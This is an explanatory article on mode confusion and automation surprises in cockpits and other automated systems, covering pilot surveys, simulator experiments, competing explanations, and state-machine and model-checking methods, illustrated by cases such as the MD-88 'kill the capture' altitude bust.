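# Mode confusion and automation surprises in aviation and weapon systems

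## What are automation modes, and what is mode confusion?

Mode confusion occurs when a person operating an automated system believes it is doing one thing while it is doing another. An automation surprise is the moment the person discovers the mismatch. Both ideas come mainly from research on airliner cockpits, where computers took over much of the handling of the aircraft in the 1980s and pilots' role became setting and watching them. Similar questions arise wherever people supervise machines that run for long stretches on their own, such as anaesthesia equipment, air-defence batteries and, lately, AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools on a person's behalf).

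A mode is a setting or state of a system that determines how it behaves and what the operator's inputs do. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses the VCR button and starts a film. When the telephone rings, she presses mute, but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode and muting is a television command. The remote has no display, and its mode buttons look the same whichever one she pressed last, so she has to remember the current mode.

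Her press of the mute button is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. The psychologist Donald Norman, who described such errors in 1981, classed them as slips, or failures to carry out an intention properly. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues doubt that classification in *Behind Human Error* (1994). The viewer pressed the button she meant to press, but she had lost track of what it would do. They conclude that a mode error is a breakdown of person and machine together. It requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same input has more than one meaning.

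### Errors that the design makes likely

Mode errors belong to a larger class, design-induced errors, in which the design of the equipment made the operator's mistake likely. Such errors were recognized before cockpits had computers. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile of him, one early problem there was an alarming number of B-17 bombers crashing on landing. Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing gear and the flaps were identical and side by side, so a tired pilot who wanted to raise the flaps after touchdown could easily raise the wheels instead. On the C-47 transport the two controls were apart and worked differently, and its crews did not make this error. The remedy was to give the controls shapes that pilots can tell apart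 by touch, which conventional aircraft still have, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022).

Each of the B-17's switches did the same job every time, so the pilot's error was reaching for the wrong one, not confusing modes. As with the remote control, though, anyone who had looked at the design could have predicted this kind of error.

After the war, Paul Fitts, who headed the laboratory's psychology branch, and Captain Richard Jones studied the problem more broadly. They collected pilots' accounts of 460 errors in operating controls and, in a companion study, 270 errors in reading instruments. For the companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or seen someone else make, and promised anonymity. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, on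 a dial that required pilots to combine the positions of several pointers, made up 13% of the accounts. Another 17% were reversals, in which a pilot read an instrument the wrong way round, so that the correction made matters worse. The errors were not confined to inexperienced pilots or to any one group, and Fitts and Jones judged that proper instrument design could eliminate most of them, though they had not yet tested this. Volunteered accounts cannot show how often pilots make an error per flight, but these did show that the errors clustered around particular features of particular dials, which random carelessness would not produce.

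Investigators at the time had attributed many such events to "pilot error." Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, treat the Fitts and Jones work as a model for asking instead what about the tools made the mistake easy to make. They write that researchers can often predict which kind of error a design will produce, but are very weak at predicting when or how often. Not everyone in the industry has accepted this approach. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that when they confronted designers with cockpit problems, the designers tended to reply that the system had performed as designed and that the crew had behaved erratically. Both statements can be true of the same event, because a system that performs as designed can still fail to do what its user expects, as when a remote control does nothing after the viewer presses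 mute.

### From flying to supervising

A pilot flying by hand moves the controls, sees and feels the aircraft respond, and corrects. Automation changed the job to supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. This change went furthest in airliners with a glass cockpit, a flight deck built around computer displays and flight-management automation. The change was contentious from the start. In their 1980 NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry wrote that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many flight-deck functions, and that the question now was whether a given function should be automated.

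The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, often to hold a chosen speed. The crew enter the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into the flight management system, a computer that works out a flight path and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. The flight director is a pair of bars on the attitude display, the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. The bars mark the pitch and bank that the automation has computed, and a pilot can follow them by hand, so the automation's mode matters even with the autopilot off. The flight mode annunciator is a display line, usually above the attitude display, that names the active modes and the armed modes, which will become active once some condition holds.

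Each of these has several modes, and the modes interact. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) pointed out that pilots of one such aircraft had at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation. Manufacturers present this as flexibility, since a pilot can pick the method that suits the moment. According to Sarter and Woods, it also requires the pilot to know how each mode flies the aircraft, how to switch smoothly between modes, and which mode is active. Some displays add to this work. On one aircraft type, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, depending on the display mode. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, though they are very different instructions.

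Automation reduced the work that an observer can see. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener describes a flight deck with less physical work but heavier demands on planning, choosing between options and monitoring. He adds that the equipment reliably did what its makers promised.

### When doing nothing becomes the error

Early research on mode error dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which act only when the user types. Leaving a word processor in the wrong mode does no harm until the next keystroke, and the screen then usually shows the mistake at once. Every mode error in such a device is therefore an error of commission, meaning that the user takes a wrong action.

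Sarter and Woods argued that this concept had become too narrow for the cockpit. A flight management system can fly an aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing without another command, and a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. The automation can also change mode without a pilot command at that moment, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or approaches an unsafe speed. Researchers call this an indirect mode change. A pilot who has lost track of the mode may therefore fail to intervene when needed, which is an error of omission, in addition to taking wrong actions.

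For that reason Sarter and Woods moved the emphasis from the wrong action to what the operator knows. They define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. This requires knowing which mode the system is in, what it is doing and what it will do next. Mode confusion is the loss of that knowledge, so that the operator's understanding of the automation no longer matches its state. Sarter and Woods also cautioned against making too much of the label. They regarded the broader term "situation awareness" as a name for several activities, including directing attention and keeping mental track of earlier inputs, and expected little from a search for the right definition. Their caution is sound, because "the crew lost mode awareness" doesn't explain whether the crew forgot a setting, never looked, or had never learned what the mode does.

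A car's cruise control is about the simplest machine that can produce the whole pattern of mode confusion. Andre and Degani describe how this happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and slow for the curve at its end. Just below 40, the cruise control began driving the car forward again. He lost control and went into the intersection, which luckily was empty.

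Drivers lift their foot all the time, and his error was failing to switch off a system he had forgotten. Andre and Degani then modelled the cruise control as a set of states with transitions between them, and found a less obvious problem. In that car the switches stood in the same position whether the system was merely on, with no speed engaged, or engaged with the driver overriding it by foot. After he lifted his foot, the car would keep slowing in the first state but stop slowing at 40 in the second. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen.

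That result depends on their condition that a driver should be able to read the state from the display without remembering what he did earlier. A driver who remembered would have been fine. The condition still seems a reasonable design standard, since a driver could easily forget pressing a button ten miles back. Sarter and Woods trace problems with mode awareness to two sources, faulty mental models of the automation and indications too opaque to reveal its state. In the cruise control example, the second was enough to cause the problem.

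Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied airline crews in the 1980s. According to Sarter and Woods, he held that the questions people most often asked on a highly automated flight deck were "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, which became the title of their 1995 journal article, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* A crew has reason to ask it only after a mode has changed unnoticed. These questions are researchers' summaries of what pilots said, and surveys and simulator studies are needed to measure how often pilots are in a position to ask them.

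### Neighbouring terms

Writers on automation use several other terms for problems between people and machines, often interchangeably. Andre and Degani call "automation surprise" ill-defined and report that some writers apply it to the errors that follow from poor mode awareness. Woods and Sarter reserve it for situations in which the automated flight system acts, or fails to act, in a way that surprises the crew. Their definition is more useful because it separates mode confusion from the crew's discovery of it.

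Suppose an airliner is approaching its top of descent, the point where it should leave its cruising altitude. The crew have programmed the descent and expect it to begin automatically, but they have forgotten to select a lower altitude on the autopilot's panel. On many airliners, the aircraft will then stay level. The crew are already in mode confusion, although nothing has yet gone wrong with the flight. The automation surprise comes when one of them notices that they have passed the descent point. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from what the aircraft does, and seldom from the displays that show the state of the automation. The discovery can come too late for the crew to recover. An automation surprise can also happen without mode confusion. If a sensor fails and the aircraft pitches up, the crew will be surprised even if they know exactly which mode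 is active.

Complacency is reduced vigilance that comes from long experience with reliable automation. Wiener reported that many pilots worried about it. In the example, the crew would be complacent if they had stopped checking the mode line before a descent because the last few hundred descents had begun on time. Complacency makes mode confusion more likely, but a complacent crew is not confused if its settings happen to be right.

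Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, over contrary evidence. For example, a crew might believe a false automatic fire message and shut down an engine, even though every other instrument shows it running normally. They can make this error while knowing the mode of every system on board.

A pilot who is out of the loop has spent so long monitoring the automation that they are no longer ready to take over. When an autopilot disconnects after six hours of cruise, the pilot may notice at once but still need time to get the feel of the aircraft. FlightGlobal quotes a 1994 remark, made after more than a decade of glass cockpits, that pilots "have to be able to act in order to maintain awareness" and that perhaps their workload should increase.

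Several of these may be present in one accident. "Mode confusion" is a fairly specific claim, and to support it investigators need evidence of the system's mode and of what the crew believed. Flight recorders often preserve the mode, but investigators mostly have to infer the beliefs from what the crew said and did.

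## How often do airline pilots lose track of the automation?

Nobody has a direct count, because flight recorders do not capture what pilots believe. Researchers have asked pilots about times the automation surprised them, and have used simulators to test what pilots know and notice. The results vary a good deal by method.

### What pilots report

Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, includes an early survey of volunteer pilots from a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that things still happened in its automation that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the 757 but had mixed feelings about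 its effect on workload and errors.

Wiener's figures indicate how many pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, but not how often it surprised each pilot or what happened.

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, mainly to have them describe specific times the automation had surprised them and specific modes they did not understand. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the type. Their answers to Wiener's two statements were much like those of his 757 pilots.

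Vertical navigation, the function that flies climbs and descents along a path the computer has calculated, was a leading source of trouble. In 38 reports, pilots described difficulty with its logic and calculations. Most of these pilots could not picture the calculated path, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do. Nine reports described a descent that failed to begin. Another 54 reports concerned data entry, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software and an entry format that worked on one aircraft failed on another. Mode changes that the pilot had not commanded accounted for 28 reports. Typically, a climb or descent at a rate the pilot had selected pushed the airspeed out of its target range, and the automation switched modes to protect the speed. The rate could then change dramatically without any action by the crew.

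In one report, a small omission led to a late, steep descent. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft stayed level even though autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time they had worked out why, they were past the point and their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started down, the computer descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path. The descent set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

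These counts do not show how often mode confusion occurred. Many of the 54 data-entry reports describe a different problem, because a pilot whose entry the computer rejects knows that something is wrong. Also, about 85% of the pilots who received the form did not return it. Those who did may have been the ones with an incident to describe, but the pilots who struggled most may also have preferred not to say so.

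A more serious doubt is whether attitude surveys measure pilots' own experience. About ten years after Wiener's study, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put fifteen of his statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different US airline and received 562 usable replies. The pattern of answers had hardly changed, even though these pilots had more experience of glass cockpits. The working paper *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* calls this stability astonishing, and explains it by proposing that survey statements call up beliefs pilots share about automation as well as their personal experience. The researchers had interviewed pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320 but had not yet flown it, and these pilots already talked about modes that "pop up" and an aircraft that would not descend when it should. A project summary, *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition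 in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, adds that hands-on experience only slightly influenced attitudes.

The researchers used the interviews to try to predict, for each survey statement, whether answers would cluster or split into two camps. They were right on nine of the ten statements they made predictions for, but they had already reviewed the survey data, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The underlying worry is still reasonable. When 55% of pilots agree that the automation surprises them, their answers reflect partly experience and partly what pilots generally say about automation, and the survey gives no way to separate the two.

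The same caution applies to the surveys that followed. Wiener (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, questioned pilots on their first day of training for an advanced aircraft, three or four months after the training, and after about a year of flying it. He and his colleagues found positive attitudes, which they thought were partly due to automation having by then proved itself to sceptical pilots. An Australian government survey of 1,268 pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, reprinted in the same volume, also found very positive attitudes, though pilots reported that the automation could still surprise them.

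### What simulators add

Observing pilots avoids some of these problems. As part of the same project as the 737-300 survey, Sarter observed ten crews learning to fly that aircraft over fifteen simulator sessions. After the first few sessions, hardly anyone had trouble entering data or finding a page. Their later errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together, and largely matched the difficulties that line pilots had described. A pilot might be able to explain what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what that implied for an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed.

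Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. The trainer had all the relevant 737-300 instruments but did not move. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind, recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures. During quiet stretches the pilots answered questions about what the automation was doing and what it would do in situations the flight did not include.

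Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern. Most had trouble with less common tasks.

The best example is the aborted takeoff. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how he would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots the 737-300's autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power. Above that speed it leaves them where they are and the pilot can move them by hand. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the twenty said they would pull the levers back, select reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked about it directly, three of them realised the omission, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back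 just in case.

Sarter and Woods concluded that thirteen pilots (65%) were not aware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Three more (15%) could describe the modes correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when the question came up. Four responded correctly at once, but one of them said he thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

The pilots answered a question about the manoeuvre without performing it. It seems likely that some who gave the wrong answer would have reacted if they had felt the levers moving forward under their hands. The experiment measured the plan they would have started with, which matters because a pilot abandoning a takeoff has very little time to form a new one.

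During the approach to landing, the aircraft follows two radio beams, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for descent. Once the automation has locked on to both, there are three ways to leave the approach mode. Three of the pilots could name all of them. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked, and six of these thought they could press the approach button a second time. If a controller had told them to turn at once to avoid other traffic, they would have had no time for trial and error.

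The experimenters also cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely. They criticised the design for signalling a failure on that display by removing indications instead of adding a warning.

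Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down. Comments in the debriefing suggested that some pilots had been unaware of such gaps in their knowledge, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by with a few familiar methods and seldom face situations that involve the rest of the system. If such unawareness is common, surveys that ask pilots whether they understand their modes will overstate their understanding, and Wiener's 20% is probably an underestimate.

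The percentages from this experiment do not apply to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods picked events they expected pilots to have trouble with and tested only twenty volunteers. Many of the questions also tested what pilots knew about the system, such as the height at which the go-around mode becomes available (five knew it), rather than whether they were keeping track of it. Sarter and Woods reasonably count both as mode awareness, since a pilot can hardly anticipate a change without knowing what triggers it, but a low score may therefore reflect a gap in knowledge rather than a lapse of attention.

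Sarter and Woods later used more realistic equipment. For *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they tested crews in a full-mission simulator of the Airbus A320, whose automation can do more without the pilot than the 737-300's. Crews still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods thought the automation's greater independence also gave crews more opportunities to intervene late or not at all.

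*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) describes an eye-tracking study of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flying a demanding one-hour scenario. The pilots watched basic flight data far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often missed automatic mode changes and often did not check the modes they had selected themselves. In other cases they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft, a problem that telling pilots to look more often would do little to fix.

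The 737-300 and 757 entered service in the 1980s, and a later questionnaire gives little sign that pilots who grew up with automation do better. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of unexpected behaviour by the automation, asked them to explain it, and analysed 178 questionnaires. In the easiest case, the aircraft overshoots the localizer after a sharp turn towards it, which could also happen to a pilot flying by hand, and 83% gave only acceptable explanations. For two cases that depended on hidden rules of the autopilot, the figure was just under half. It fell to 29% when a late change of runway left the aircraft on its old heading, and to 21% when a properly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions.

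Neither years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft predicted who would do well. Fewer than 5% of the pilots had rated their own knowledge of automation as small. They had no displays to consult and may not have flown the aircraft types in question, so the scores reflect their general understanding, not their performance in a cockpit. Still, captains, who averaged nearly 11,000 hours, did no better than first officers, who averaged 2,400, which suggests that flying the aircraft does not correct these gaps.

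### What happens on ordinary flights

The most useful evidence on the rate comes from a Dutch survey of 200 airline pilots, *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017). The researchers recruited participants through the pilots' union, pilot websites and preflight briefings. They asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported an event.

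Based on the replies, a pilot is estimated to have about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed, height or position that reduces the safety margin. One case involved damage to the aircraft. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in the more complex flight-control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

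The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. That is rare for an individual pilot, but an airline with a thousand pilots would have some 3,000 surprises a year and perhaps 300 undesired states, although two pilots on the same flight would sometimes report the same event. Woods and Sarter similarly judged that such breakdowns occur now and then in service, mostly without significant consequences, and contribute to an accident only when other problems coincide.

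The estimate relies on memory, and pilots forget trivial events, so the true number could well be higher. It could also be lower if pilots who had been surprised were keener to take part. Pilots can be surprised without being confused about the mode. One Dutch pilot said that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of it, which is surprising for a fraction of a second even though the reason is clear. A crew may instead have the wrong mode in mind, land safely and never find out, and surveys can't count those cases. The simulator studies suggest that there may be many of them, but can't be used to estimate how many.

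Incident reports show what kinds of automation surprise occur, but not how often. Pilots in the United States can file reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and by 1991 researchers were already searching these for problems with flight management systems. Mauro and colleagues chose their cases partly from earlier research on pilots' reports. The reports cannot supply a rate because they do not include a count of the flights on which nothing happened and, as Sarter and Woods pointed out, they cover only incidents severe enough to threaten safety.

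### The dispute over explanation

Researchers broadly agree that pilots lose track of the automation. They disagree about what kind of failure this is.

Some researchers look for the cause in the individual. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed a model in which a person who trusts an automated system too much pays it less attention. This tendency grows as long as nothing contradicts that trust, until the person misses something and loses awareness of the situation. The model assumes there is a best way to distribute attention, against which an observer can judge the operator.

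The other tradition treats crew and automation as one system and describes a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between them. Woods and Sarter, who belong to this tradition, hold that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the pilot's understanding of it has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) developed a related account based on sense-making, the continuous effort to fit what one sees to what one expects. Pilots interpret the instruments through their current understanding of the flight and may overlook cues that do not fit until the mismatch grows too large to ignore. They then have to rebuild their understanding, often in a hurry.

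De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used data from the Dutch survey to test whether excessive trust or the sense-making model better explains automation surprises. They reasoned that if excessive trust causes surprises, a surprise should reduce that trust. But 59% of the 180 pilots said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale. They also argued that complacent pilots would need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, whereas 89% said they had noticed the problem themselves. Pilots named wrong manual input (24%) and lack of knowledge about the system (19%) as causes. De Boer and Dekker put excessive trust or complacency at 12% and poor situation awareness at 8%. They concluded that the data fitted the sense-making model on all three points.

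The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Pilots were reporting their own trust, and de Boer and Dekker note that nobody has found a strong link between the trust people report and how closely they monitor. A pilot who learns that the automation did what it was designed to do also has no particular reason to trust it less. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed "What is it doing now?", which selects events the pilot noticed, so a high figure for pilots noticing the problem themselves was almost guaranteed.

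The percentages for causes do not all share a denominator. The 12% for complacency is a share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, while the percentages for the other causes seem to be shares of the 180 events. As a share of events, complacency comes to 21%, slightly ahead of lack of knowledge. The most common answer was a system malfunction, at 63%. De Boer and Dekker read this as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system, since certified aircraft systems seldom break. They may be right, but the result then depends on their interpretation rather than on what the pilots ticked. They acknowledge that self-reports and voluntary participation may have distorted the data.

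Dekker had argued the general point for years. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" are folk models, everyday labels that sound like explanations but are not. The reasoning is circular when an accident report says a crew missed a mode change because they were complacent, and the evidence of their complacency is that they missed the change. De Boer and Dekker repeat the criticism strongly, writing that such terms have no explanatory power and ultimately only blame the operator.

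Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation separately from how well a person performs, and that a large body of experiments supports these concepts. They have the better case on this narrower question. If an eye-tracker shows that a pilot stopped checking the mode line before he missed a change, "reduced monitoring" is a finding separate from the error. The charge of relabelling holds much better against investigators who infer the pilot's state of mind from the outcome alone.

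Much of what remains is disagreement about whether the failure lies in individual pilots or in the larger system that includes their training and aircraft. On the aborted-takeoff question, thirteen of twenty trained airline pilots each lacked the same piece of knowledge. The likely cause is something they have in common, such as their training or the way the aircraft displays its modes, and correcting them one by one would leave that cause in place for the next class.

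## How does a mode change without the operator noticing?

Operators sometimes miss a mode change because they were looking elsewhere. But some designs would mislead even a pilot who watched every display and remembered the whole manual. An analyst can find such designs on paper, usually by describing the system as a state machine, which lists the system's possible states, the events that can happen to it, and the transitions, meaning which state each event leads to.

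Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, use a reading lamp to show how a device can seem unpredictable to its user. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on only if a latch inside the switch catches. An engineer who can see the latch can predict what each press will do, but the user can't see it, so for her the same press sometimes turns on the light and sometimes does nothing. Barshi and colleagues call this non-determinism, although the lamp follows fixed rules and the user only lacks the information to predict it.

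An analyst can describe the operator's mental model, her understanding of how the system behaves, as a second state machine, normally simpler than the system's own. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, points out that a mental model should leave out whatever the operator does not need to know. Simplicity becomes a problem only if some sequence of events leaves the two machines in states that no longer match, so that, for example, she expects the aircraft to level off while the autopilot is set to keep climbing. If the display still looks the way she expects, she has no reason to suspect anything.

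### Does the interface carry enough information?

The cruise control that Andre and Degani modelled has this flaw. Write d(s) for what the driver can see on the controls when the system is in state s, and next(s, e) for the state that follows event e. If s₁ is "merely on" and s₂ is "engaged but overridden by foot", then d(s₁) = d(s₂), yet lifting the foot has a different result in each. A sound interface would satisfy this rule:

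If d(s₁) = d(s₂), then for every event e, next(s₁, e) and next(s₂, e) are equivalent for the user's task.

The last few words matter because an automated system has many internal differences that no user needs to see.

Degani, by then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann built a fuller procedure on this idea. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, deal with the information an interface provides, not its graphics, and count manuals and training as part of that information. The analyst starts with a model of the machine, a list of the groups of states that the task requires the user to tell apart, and a user model drawn from the display and the manual. The machine and the user model then run in step through every combination they can reach. For each reachable pair (u, s), where u is the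 user model's state and s the machine's, the analyst checks that:

- group(u) = group(s), so the user never places the machine in the wrong group;
- every action that has an effect in s also appears in u, so the user can't trigger a change she has not been told about;
- every action that u offers works in s, so the user does not count on a change that the machine will not make.

An interface that showed every internal state would pass the test, but nobody could use it, so Heymann and Degani also look for the simplest interface that is still correct. The test checks only whether the interface gives the user the information she needs, so a tiny indicator in a corner passes as easily as a large one in front of her.

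In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) checked the specification of a driver-supervised system for two kinds of ambiguity. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not settle what the system should do, all traceable to three ambiguities in the text. In another 52, the interface failed at least one test of whether it conveyed the system's internal state to the driver. These counts don't indicate how often a driver would encounter such a transition.

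### Design features linked to mode confusion

In the 1990s, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues listed six kinds of design feature that tend to cause mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. An analyst can go through a specification and mark each place where one occurs.

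*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues in Leveson's group, examines the descent logic of a flight management system. The researchers worked from a pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner but made up much of the detail, so their findings do not describe the real aircraft. In their system, an aircraft descending along its computed path may still be too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit begins. The automation then stops the descent and holds the aircraft level until it is three knots below the limit, when the descent resumes. The pilot commands neither change, so both are indirect mode changes. Feedback is also poor, because the flight mode annunciator reads the same throughout. The pilot sees only a message on another screen that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit, and has to work out from the altimeter that the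 descent has stopped.

The same system handles speed errors inconsistently. When the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, a message tells the pilot to add drag, and he must extend the speed brakes himself. When it is more than five knots too slow, a message tells him to reduce drag, but he doesn't have to act, because the automation adds thrust if the speed falls ten knots below target. A pilot who learned from the second case to expect the automation to correct the speed would wait too long to extend the speed brakes in the first.

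A mode indication is ambiguous when it can stand for several behaviours. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that researchers studying the MD-11 found many mode annunciations that looked alike but could correspond to very different flight paths. They also found that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of the rules governing the modes.

Limits on authority are cases in which the system refuses or overrides a command. Mauro and colleagues included an example in their questionnaire. An autopilot is about to level off at a selected altitude when air traffic control assigns a lower one, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. By their account, the autopilot had already entered its altitude-capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off, and no longer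 responded to new inputs. The altitude at which this mode begins depends on the aircraft's energy (its speed and height), so it varies between flights and pilots cannot memorize it.

The items on Leveson's list are only possible defects. Levelling off at a selected altitude, for example, is an indirect mode change that few pilots would want to do without. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore leave it to human-factors experts to decide which of the marked places are dangerous.

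### The altitude capture on the MD-88

An unintended side effect is a second result of an action that the operator took for another purpose. The best-known example, which researchers call "kill the capture", comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA Ames described the incident, one of five altitude deviations in the study.

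The pitch mode of the MD-88's autopilot determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a chosen rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen speed, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can separately arm altitude capture, which stops the climb at the selected altitude. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches to a fourth pitch mode, also called altitude capture, to level off smoothly. The switch also disarms the capture setting, because the level-off has begun.

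The crew were at 2,100 feet with clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain selected an altitude of 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture it, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the plane passed 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture mode. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb.

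| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 ft and starts the climb | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Level-off |
| Captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | Level-off |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Level-off |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | No | Level-off |

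As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet as a warning sounded. The capture had armed, but he had cancelled it himself. In the first three rows of the table, turning the wheel changes how fast the aircraft climbs, but in the third it also removes the 5,000-foot limit.

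A slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* breaks the action down further. The pilot looks at the altimeter, the vertical speed and the mode annunciator, then reaches for the wheel, and the mode changes while his hand is moving. More careful checking beforehand would not have helped him, because no one can read a changed display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. He then had perhaps ten or fifteen seconds to notice the change before reaching 5,000 feet. The only difference on the display from a normal climb was a blank window where the word "ALT" had been. A pilot would have had to notice that the word was missing and know what that meant.

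### Running the two machines side by side

Palmer's team saw this because a crew triggered it by accident during a simulator session. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wanted to find such cases without waiting for a crew to trigger them. He used model checking, in which a program explores every state a state machine can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule.

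His description of the autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. Pilot actions and the aircraft's progress, such as coming near the selected altitude, change their values. The mental model has a single variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. It changes when the pilot presses the capture button or the aircraft reaches the altitude, and at no other time. Rushby then stated the rule that ties the two together:

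pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture)

The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. The violation occurs when the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. This is the same sequence as Palmer's event without the switch to airspeed mode, which turned out to be irrelevant.

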